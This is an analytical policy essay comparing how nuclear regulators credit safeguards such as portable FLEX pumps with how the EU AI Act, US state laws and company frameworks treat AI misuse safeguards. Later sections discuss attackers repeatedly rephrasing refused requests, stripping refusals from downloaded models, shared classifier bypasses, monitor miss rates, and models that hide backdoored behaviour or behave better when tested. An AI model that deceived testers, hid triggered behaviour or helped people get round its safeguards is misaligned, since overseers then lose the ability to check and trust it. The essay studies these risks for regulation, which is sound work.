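The failure rates in the PRA come largely from equipment that received special treatment, so the PRA will understate the effect of switching to cheaper valves if those fail more often. Owners address this by recalculating the risk on the assumption that all the low-significance equipment fails several times as often, and they must keep monitoring how it performs. The higher assumed failure rates are a sensible haircut, but nobody can be sure in advance that they are high enough.

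*Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B*, a study for the NRC's advisory committee, describes an option that goes further than the NRC has. It would replace requirements for redundancy and diversity with a reliability goal for the whole system, which a single very reliable pump might meet.

### Portable pumps and generators

The most direct case of regulatory credit involves equipment that plants bought after Fukushima. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of electrical power and of its normal source of cooling water. The industry responded with a strategy called FLEX, which relies on portable pumps, generators and air compressors that workers connect in an emergency.

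The same equipment could help in more ordinary accidents. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, noted that plants often did not have to include it in their PRAs but could gain credit for the extra safety margin if they did. *Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction in Nuclear Power Plants* describes the equipment as unused most of the time and examines ways to cut operating costs with it.

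The principle was easy to accept because Regulatory Guide 1.174 says a PRA should reflect the actual plant, including the owner's voluntary measures. It was harder to estimate how often the equipment would fail. Presley (2017), in *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*, described the industry's failure data as extremely limited and warned that existing methods for estimating human error might not suit all the tasks involved. In comments on the industry's draft guidance, NRC staff insisted that owners could not use qualitative arguments in place of numerical estimates.

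The NRC had already given credit for FLEX equipment by September 2020, although data remained one of two unsolved problems, according to *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis* (Montecalvo, 2020). By then, an owners' group had collected test results from many plants, and the NRC had audited the group's draft analysis.

NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) lists weaknesses that would have affected the credit:

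- The group had no explicit definition of a failure. Some generators counted as having started successfully because battery charging cables were available, although nobody had verified that procedures kept the cables with the equipment.
- Some tests may have run the machines without a full load, which can hide faults in parts such as the cooling system.
- One statistical method, for equipment with few tests, relied heavily on engineering judgment.
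- The analysis did not cover common-cause failures or the time that equipment was unavailable.

Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the statistics for the NRC and found that the data for one type of pump came from only two pumps at a single site.

The group's revised report, *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022), gives results from 99 plants up to about 2019. It includes a written definition of failure and omits the method that had troubled the auditors. The chance that a machine fails to start is roughly the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. For pumps, the report adds 0.5 to the 75 failures and 1 to the 2,236 attempts, a standard statistical adjustment that matters more when data are scarce.

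| | Attempts to start | Failures to start | Chance of failing to start | Failure rate while running, per hour | Chance of failing to start or to run for 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portable diesel pumps | 2,236 | 75 | 3.4% | 1.55% | About 33% |
| Portable diesel generators | 1,549 | 67 | 4.4% | 1.03% | About 25% |

The last column is an extrapolation that assumes a constant failure rate. The 256 pumps ran for 1,065 hours in total, or about four hours each, mostly in short tests, so there was little evidence about how a pump performs twenty hours into a run. The figures may be too high because they include early problems and give no credit for quick repairs. But they also leave out common-cause failures and crew mistakes, which would raise them.

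### What the pump is worth

Suppose the owner of the plant in the earlier example wants to take one emergency generator out of service for 18 more days a year to maintain it while the reactor runs. That generator would be unavailable about 9% of the time instead of 4%, and the chance of losing both generators would double to 0.4%. The change would add 4 core damage accidents per million years (0.000004 per year), which is in Region II.

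The owner now counts a portable pump that could cool the core if everything else failed. The increase in risk is 4 times the probability that the pump fails to cool the core.

| Assumption about the portable pump | Chance that it does not help | Increase per million years | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No credit | 100% | 4.0 | II |
| One pump, needed for 24 hours, at the 2022 failure rates | 33% | 1.3 | II |
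| Pump fails three times in ten | 30% | 1.2 | II |
| Pump fails one time in ten, and the crew is too late two times in ten | 28% | 1.1 | II |
| Pump and an independent spare, at the 2022 failure rates | 11% | 0.4 | III |
| Pump fails one time in ten | 10% | 0.4 | III |

The result falls in the stricter region when the chance of failure exceeds 25%. An owner who assumed in 2017 that the pump failed one time in ten would have claimed Region III. With the later data, a single pump would not qualify for Region III. A spare could restore the credit, but only if the two pumps rarely failed together and the crew had time to switch.

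At many plants, using the wrong region would not change the decision. The owner would have to provide more analysis and show that the plant's total core damage frequency was below 100 per million years, and the NRC might still agree. The mistake matters more at a plant whose total risk is high or unknown.

The pump may also be hardest to deploy when the plant needs it most, because a storm or earthquake that cuts grid power could also block the route from the storage building and delay the crew. The analyst should therefore assume a higher chance of failure for those events than for an ordinary power cut. Cooper and Franklin (2020) applied a newer NRC method to the human actions in such scenarios.

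### Has the approach made plants safer?

Supporters argue that PRA directs money and attention to the equipment that matters. According to the 1999 paper, the main weakness of the traditional rules is that they cannot measure how much each system or operator action contributes to risk. A week spent documenting an unimportant valve leaves an engineer less time for the emergency generators. PRA can also show where the rules demand too little, as the Reactor Safety Study did for small leaks.

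The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, reports that the average core damage frequency of American plants fell by a factor of ten between 1992 and 2020. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) presents this as an effect of risk-informed programs. Part of the fall is probably real, because plants did replace equipment and fix weaknesses that PRAs had revealed. But core damage frequency is calculated with a model, so it also falls when analysts replace a pessimistic assumption with a realistic one, even if nothing at the plant changes. Training, maintenance and other NRC rules also changed over the same period, and NEI's guidance does not separate their effects.

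Accidents are too rare to show whether estimates of core damage frequency are accurate. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is about 250 per million reactor-years, compared with the NRC's guideline of 100. The comparison is crude, because Chernobyl had a very different design and three of the five cores were at one site, but it gives some reason to doubt very low estimates.

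The most serious objection to relying on PRA is that the models are incomplete. Analysts can handle uncertainty about a pump's failure rate by running the calculation with a range of values, but they cannot do this for an accident they have not imagined. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, points out that PRAs cannot explicitly model the influence of organizational performance. This is a large omission, because poor management disabled several safeguards at once at Bhopal and Buncefield.

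Estimating human error is a related problem. In the pump example, raising the crew's chance of being late from zero to two in ten moves the result into a different region. Analysts have far less evidence about how often crews are late than about the pump, because crews almost never perform these tasks in a real emergency.

The analysis could also be tuned to give the answer the owner wants. The owner chooses the methods, pays for the work and can see where the boundary lies. Kee and Johnson conclude that the regulator's role in reviewing such analyses is inconsistent with the owner's in certain narrow but important areas. The NRC makes the owner responsible for justifying the methods and expects the result to hold under other reasonable assumptions. These checks help with assumptions that reviewers can see, but are less useful against many small choices that are each defensible and all favor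 the same result.

The deterministic rules also depend on judgments about probability, as the 1999 paper acknowledges, since someone had to decide which accidents were likely enough to put on the list. A PRA, like LOPA, at least gives reviewers written assumptions to challenge. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to base the decision on it alone.

### Why defense in depth is a separate test

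A change that adds almost nothing to the core damage frequency can still fail under Regulatory Guide 1.174 if it weakens defense in depth. The NRC reasons that successive protections also guard against unforeseen failures, which neither the PRA nor the traditional analysis includes.

Suppose a PRA estimates that core damage occurs once per million years. A stronger containment building would then appear to prevent very few releases, and an owner might argue for cheaper maintenance of its seals. But that argument depends on the estimate, and if the true rate is 100 times higher, the containment prevents 100 times as many releases. The guide therefore includes a test of whether a change preserves a reasonable balance between preventing accidents, containing radioactive material and protecting the public.

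The guide has six other considerations, including whether systems stay redundant, independent and diverse, and whether the change makes human error more likely. Another is whether the plant would rely too much on procedures and temporary measures in place of permanent equipment. So even if the portable pump keeps the increase in Region III, the owner has to justify depending on workers to fetch and connect it while a permanent generator is out of service.

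This test has no natural limit, since a regulator can always imagine one more failure. The NRC's advisory committee warned in 1999 that the agency needed a way to decide how much defense in depth was necessary and sufficient. Nourbakhsh suggests relying on PRA when both the uncertainty and the stakes are low, and on defense in depth when they are high. That is a reasonable starting point, but the NRC must still judge how uncertain an estimate is.

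### Licensing new reactors from the PRA

At existing plants, PRA modifies requirements that engineers originally set without it, but for some new designs it helps to set the requirements from the start. The main method for doing this is in NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), known as NEI 18-04. It applies to reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, such as gas or molten salt.

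The designer uses the PRA to identify accident sequences and estimate their frequency and the radiation dose they would cause. The designer compares each sequence with a target that allows higher doses only for rarer events, then determines which equipment keeps the plant within the target. This equipment is placed in one of three classes: safety-related, not safety-related but subject to special treatment, or neither. A panel judges separately whether the design has enough defense in depth, and it can require more. Following NEI 18-04 does not exempt a designer from existing regulations.

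Part 53, an optional licensing route, builds risk analysis into the regulations. The NRC's commissioners affirmed it on March 25, 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and it took effect on April 29. The NRC wrote it because Congress had asked, by law, for a framework that would suit any reactor technology. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the older routes in Parts 50 and 52, which remain available. The NRC expects it to reduce duplicated reviews and let developers complete licensing in stages.

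This flexibility suits designs that the old rules did not anticipate, but it will give PRA the most influence where its data are weakest. Even for portable diesel pumps, which are simple commercial machines, producing the 2022 failure rates took ten years from the NRC's order. A developer can compensate for weak data with larger safety margins, more testing or a design that depends on fewer active parts.

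Owners of existing reactors can make some changes without NRC approval if the changes meet the criteria in the rule 10 CFR 50.59. Those criteria may not readily apply to a plant licensed under NEI 18-04, because more of its licensing basis comes from the PRA. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which offers a risk-informed alternative. To use it, owners must request the necessary exemptions and propose license conditions.

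## Do current AI rules let safeguards lower a model's obligations?

Safeguards do not affect which AI models fall into the most heavily regulated tier in the EU or under new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The owner of an American reactor can use a risk estimate to ask for a lighter requirement, but an AI developer cannot get its model into a lower tier by showing that its safeguards work. Safeguards count later, when the developer decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

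### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers (usually the developers) of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a model has "systemic risk," its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities," which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

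Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs:

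6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is just over the threshold, while a model half the size would be under it. Safeguards don't change the figure, just as they don't change the tonnes of chlorine counted under the Seveso Directive.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so this duty can arise before training starts, when most safeguards do not yet exist.

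The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The Act's criteria for this include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, but not its safeguards.

### Contesting the classification

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will judge these arguments.

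A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it bears the burden of proof. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture and how the provider selected the training data. The standard also rises as "the most advanced models" improve, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations should have a better case now than in 2024.

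The other possible argument is that the model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the Commission considers existing or planned mitigations "not suitable grounds" for excluding a model on this basis, because the model still poses risks that the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can count the same safeguards toward its duty to reduce those risks.

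The example model from the first section, which could help someone build a biological weapon, therefore stays in the systemic-risk tier however well its classifier works. The developer can use the classifier as part of its case that it has met that tier's duties.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider could argue there that a model's trained-in refusals are among its specific characteristics. The European Commission probably has the better reading, because *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, and a model that refuses a request may still be capable of fulfilling it.

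The answer is less clear if the developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, because the model may then never learn it. This reduces the hazard itself, much as a chemical firm does when it replaces chlorine with something less toxic. But it would probably not change the model's tier, since a model trained without virology could still match the most advanced models at hacking or persuasion.

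A provider's duties continue while it contests a classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

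The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, the amendments address problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The briefing still describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). Providers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

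### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance, offers limited relief. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code exempts a model from some checks if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that qualifies as a safe reference.

A reference model must either have gone on sale before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The provider must know the model well, and is presumed to if it developed the model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

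The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

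The table applies these conditions to hypothetical models. The reference model scores 70 on a general benchmark and 40 on a biology benchmark, and its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests.

| New model | General score | Biology score | Dangerous requests blocked | Similarly safe or safer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly weaker, same classifier | 68 | 39 | 99% | Yes |
| Slightly weaker, no classifier | 68 | 39 | 0% | No |
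| Equally capable, better classifier | 70 | 40 | 99.9% | Yes |
| More capable, better classifier | 78 | 52 | 99.9% | No |

Stronger safeguards cannot make up for a clear increase in a model's capabilities, although weaker safeguards can disqualify the model. Safeguards do help indirectly. If a recent reference model passed its full assessment only because of its classifier, a later model with the same capabilities and classifier benefits from that result.

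The relief removes several outside checks. The provider no longer has to arrange an independent evaluation of the risk before release or give independent evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update to its risk report that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the report. The provider must still assess the risks, maintain safeguards, report incidents and send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its use of the relief.

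Like EPA's Program 1, this relief removes checks that might show that a safeguard has failed. Suppose someone finds a way around a classifier that the reference model and the new model share. The reference model may then lose its reference status, but the provider has up to six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped. Independent testing would be most useful during those months. The provider must still update its risk report within a reasonable time if its case for the new model's safety no longer holds.

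The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. Protecting the weaker model from theft would achieve little. This exemption does not depend on the provider's safeguards.

### The decision to release

Safeguards count most when a provider decides whether to proceed with a model. Under the Code, the provider defines risk tiers based on capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the provider must reduce it before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access.

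The provider's report to the AI Office must compare the model's net risk, with safeguards in place, to its gross risk, when testers draw out its full abilities. The regulator therefore sees both, but only the gross risk affects the tier. The more the provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including against deliberate attacks.

The Code has no equivalent of the Basel Committee's table of haircuts, so each provider proposes and justifies its own margin. Signing the Code also does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonized standards can do that, and according to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October.

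### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold, so the model in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10^25, would be in the EU's upper tier but outside California's law. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have the heaviest duties. A developer cannot change its status by adding safeguards.

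Revenue does not measure hazard, so two companies could train equally dangerous models and the one with less revenue would have fewer duties. Lawmakers presumably wanted to spare startups those duties, but a small company may also have fewer people working on safeguards.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model. It must follow that framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes the developer's own standard legally binding but does not specify how good a safeguard must be.

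New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar design. Both focus on large developers of frontier models, and safeguards do not exempt a developer. New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would also have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safeguards would have mattered a great deal under that test, but later amendments removed it and brought the law closer to California's.

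### What companies require of themselves

The big developers' own frameworks also sort models by capability first. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in biology, for example, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company externally launches a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels.

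Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how this works when tests are inconclusive. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a biological or similar weapon, so it applied its stricter set of protections, which included classifiers to block such help and tighter security around the model. These protections made the release acceptable under Anthropic's policy but did not change its assessment of what the model could do.

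The Seveso Directive also counts safeguards only after setting a site's tier, but a public authority judges them, whereas an AI developer judges its own safeguards and can rewrite its framework. OpenAI's framework let the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

The table sorts these rules by the four places where credit can enter.

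| Where credit could enter | EU Act and Code | State laws | Company frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of tier | No | No | No |
| Size of a requirement | Slightly, because the detail of reports should be proportionate to the risk | No | No, because capability determines how much protection is needed |
| Risk scenarios | Yes, in judging whether the risk is acceptable | Only through the developer's own framework | Yes, in deciding on release |
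| Outside checks | Indirectly, for "similarly safe or safer" models | No | The company decides |

The third row is closest to nuclear practice. If a developer treats a weapons scenario as unlikely because its classifier would block the request, the developer is "taking credit" for the classifier, as a reactor owner does for a pump.

### Should safeguards affect the tier?

The Commission argues for gross classification on the grounds that a safeguard manages a risk without removing it, so someone must keep checking that it works. Net classification would remove the duty to check. If a classifier took a model out of the upper tier and users then found a reliable way around the classifier, the model would move back up, but its provider might have no incident reporting or recent evaluations. The Commission could make the provider monitor the classifier as a condition of the lower tier, but that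 would restore much of the work the lower tier was supposed to save.

Regulators would also find it hard to decide which safeguards deserve credit. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' results are hard to compare because providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. It also finds limited visibility into how providers respond to new findings after deployment. Martino Lena writes that providers still partly define "safe" by their own criteria. Neither source is about classification, but a tier based on safeguards would depend on these same judgments.

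The case for gross classification is especially strong for models that anyone can download. According to the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, early notice is especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open source. Once people have their own copies, the provider can no longer repair a safeguard, and users can often remove refusals with a little extra training. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if doing so uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes far less, so the person who does it would normally have no duties as a provider. If the original developer had also escaped the upper tier because of those refusals, nobody would be responsible for the systemic risk.

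The case for net classification rests on proportionality and incentives. Chemical companies made both arguments to EPA in the 1990s. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, because it regulated models by their cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He was arguing for attention to actual risk rather than for crediting safeguards specifically, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

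The incentive argument seems weaker for AI than for chemicals. EPA's rule gives a chemical plant little reward for buying a scrubber, but an AI developer that follows the Code or its own framework may be unable to release a dangerous model without good safeguards. Being able to release the model is a much larger reward than a shorter list of reporting duties.

Proportionality is a more serious problem, though mostly because of the threshold itself. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They proposed remedies including a higher threshold, a quicker way to contest classification and thresholds based on capabilities. None of these would require regulators to judge a safeguard. LexisNexis'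 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

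## How do AI safeguards differ from physical and financial ones?

Someone has to judge whether safeguards work, even when they cannot lower a model's tier. How far regulators can borrow older methods for this depends on how much a misuse classifier resembles a dike, a pump or a pledge of bonds. At least six differences could matter. Most have a precedent in an older regime, and the main exception arises with models that anyone can download.

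### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which are also very useful to states and could also cause mass destruction. In this comparison, AI chips correspond to uranium as the input that governments can track. The paper argues that the comparisons people have made with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press miss the national security risks.

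Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the main objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies dominate AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that an analogy can help even when the two fields differ, because it can supply concepts, show which policies failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

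That is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator should treat a classifier like a pump. The objections are also weaker here than they look, because most concern weapons and treaties, where an inspector may have to find material that a government is hiding. A reactor regulator knows who owns the plant and can demand evidence from the owner, and a regulator of large AI companies is in a similar position. Hatz found that the works on domestic safety regulation, one of four groups in the review, were quite optimistic about adapting existing frameworks.

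### Attackers instead of random faults

Relief valves stick because of dirt or corrosion, so an engineer can estimate from past tests how often this will happen. But someone who wants an AI's help with a weapon can keep rephrasing a refused request. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. LOPA's two main inputs, how often trouble starts and how often a layer fails, can also rise together, because news of a bypass attracts more attempts.

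Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that older models of redundant systems assume a fixed pattern of demands, even if that pattern is unknown. With AI safeguards, an attacker chooses the demands. In the paper's tests, one filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another, so its failure rate depended on which attack was used.

Nuclear regulation also has to account for attackers. Separately from the safety analysis, the NRC has long required plant owners to defend against a "design basis threat," a defined group of attackers with certain weapons and skills, and has used mock assaults to test the guards. Owners do not have to defend against an enemy state. Because the regulator specifies an attacker and checks whether the defense holds, it does not need to estimate how often an attack will succeed. This approach should carry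 over to AI fairly well. The main difference is that an assault on a reactor takes a trained team willing to risk their lives, while an attempt on a chatbot takes seconds, so a realistic test of an AI safeguard needs far more attempts.

Bank regulators have a milder version of the problem. Banks shift toward whatever gets lenient treatment under capital rules, as when borrowers pledge the weakest bonds in a haircut band. But a supervisor can inspect and penalize a bank, which is harder to do with a person misusing a model, who may be anonymous.

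### Scarce failure data

Regulators of older technologies have often lacked failure data as well. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods could not establish how reliable life-critical software is. Even for a less demanding target, such as being 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million realistic trials without a failure.

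A company with a popular model has many trials of its safeguards. It may process more requests in a day than all the portable pumps at American reactors have had test starts. But a dangerous request that gets past a classifier is harder to notice than a pump that doesn't start, because nothing flags the miss and any harm happens later and somewhere else.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated grader to judge whether an answer was harmful, and its verdicts were inconsistent in 4.7% of repeated judgments. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, which use software tools on a person's behalf. One check, a language model, missed 1.4% of the actions it should have stopped if passing an action to a human counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not. The nuclear industry had a similar problem when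 it first analyzed its portable pumps without an explicit definition of failure.

The industry could fix that mistake and keep most of its data, because a diesel pump tested in 2015 was still much the same machine in 2019. Data on an AI safeguard may go out of date when attackers change their methods, even if the safeguard stays the same.

### Products that change within weeks

Chemical and nuclear rules generally assume slow change. EPA, for example, gives an operator six months to redo a worst-case analysis after a major alteration. Collateral is a closer match for AI, since a bond's value changes every day. The Basel Committee raises the haircut when a bank revalues its collateral less often, and the same idea could apply to a classifier. But a bank can look up a bond's price, while a developer has to run new tests to find out how well a classifier works.

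A newer version of a model is not always better at a particular job. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions it should have stopped, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 or 38, depending on how Yang collected the answers.

The tester may not know which version of a model it tested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, but an older version answered some or all of the cases in 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a data field that recorded which model had replied. A chemical inspector can assume that the scrubber on the site is the one described in the safety report, unless someone has altered the plant.

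### Good behavior during tests

A model might recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. This also has precedents. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test, and measurements on the road helped expose the cheating. Some banks shrink their balance sheets just before a reporting date, so regulators sometimes ask for averages over the whole quarter.

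In those cases people decided to cheat, and investigators could look for their code and emails. A model might learn to cheat during training without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and describes the evidence for this as recent and tentative. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to misbehave when it saw a certain trigger. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. The experiment is good evidence that a model can hide a behavior from testers who don't know the trigger, but not that such behavior arises without deliberate training.

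The problem is most serious for trained-in refusals, because they are part of the model under test. A separate classifier depends less on the model's cooperation, so surprise tests and checks on real traffic, which worked for cars, should work better for classifiers than for refusals.

### Safeguards that someone can remove

A developer can switch off a classifier with a single setting, by mistake or as a favor to a trusted customer. Physical and financial safeguards can also be removed. The flare at Bhopal was disconnected, and banks get no regulatory credit for guarantees that can be cancelled. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, a regulator can treat the risk in much the same way, by asking who can change the setting and whether the system records each change.

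The comparison with physical and financial safeguards fails for models that people can download. The user then controls both the hazard and the safeguards, and can delete a filter or retrain the model to stop refusing requests. According to Hatz, the literature recognizes that releasing a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) has no direct nuclear parallel.

The nearest chemical comparison is a firm that sells chlorine with a scrubber, knowing that some customers will throw the scrubber away. But the Seveso Directive would apply to any customer with 10 tonnes or more of chlorine, whereas most people who hold a copy of a model have no comparable duties. Unlike chlorine, a model is also not used up.

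### One bypass that works everywhere

A dike that crumbles in Ohio doesn't weaken the dikes in Texas, but if thousands of businesses use the same model with the same classifier, a way around the classifier may work on all of them the same day.

AIG was in a similar position in finance, because many banks relied on it for protection. The NRC has a policy on digital systems because reactor computers that run identical software can fail together. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that AI models from different companies can also fail together, because they learn from overlapping public data. A firm that buys its coding model from one vendor and its security reviewer from another may therefore get less independence than it expects. Ghanem treats part of this argument as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured whether models that write, defend and test software all fail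 together.

Central control also makes repairs faster. A company that hosts its model can correct a classifier for every customer at once, whereas British regulators had to request studies from 50 separate sites after Buncefield. But the company must first learn about a bypass, and it has no such control over downloaded copies of the model.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

The traditional remedy for a shared fault is to combine different designs, but this works as well as engineers hope only if the designs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told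 not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

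Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA group had since reached the same conclusion as they had, using programs written by a method close to the critics' own.

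Redundancy did improve reliability in the experiment. Single programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while sets of three that decided by majority vote failed in 0.004%, an improvement by a factor of about 17. Based on the failure counts in the original paper, the factor would have been more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated how much safer the extra programs made the system.

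*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The 48 acceptable programs came from many different models and were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible sets of three had no failures. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a different model would not necessarily interpret better.

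Ghanem describes a larger study by Nogueira and colleagues of 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs improved results less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

### Seven safeguards on two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards rather than ordinary programs. They applied seven to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023: a "guard" model that classifies requests and answers, two text filters, two detectors that read the main model's internal activity, a cautionary instruction, and a method that queries the model several times with altered prompts and takes a vote. They then used automated attacks to try to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests from a public benchmark, running the main attack three times against each safeguard and against the unprotected model.

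They recorded which requests got past each safeguard. Two safeguards with identical lists would have a correlation of 1. However, some requests are easier than others, so the lists would look alike even if the safeguards shared no particular weakness. To allow for this, the researchers compared separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguard. The correlations between those runs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

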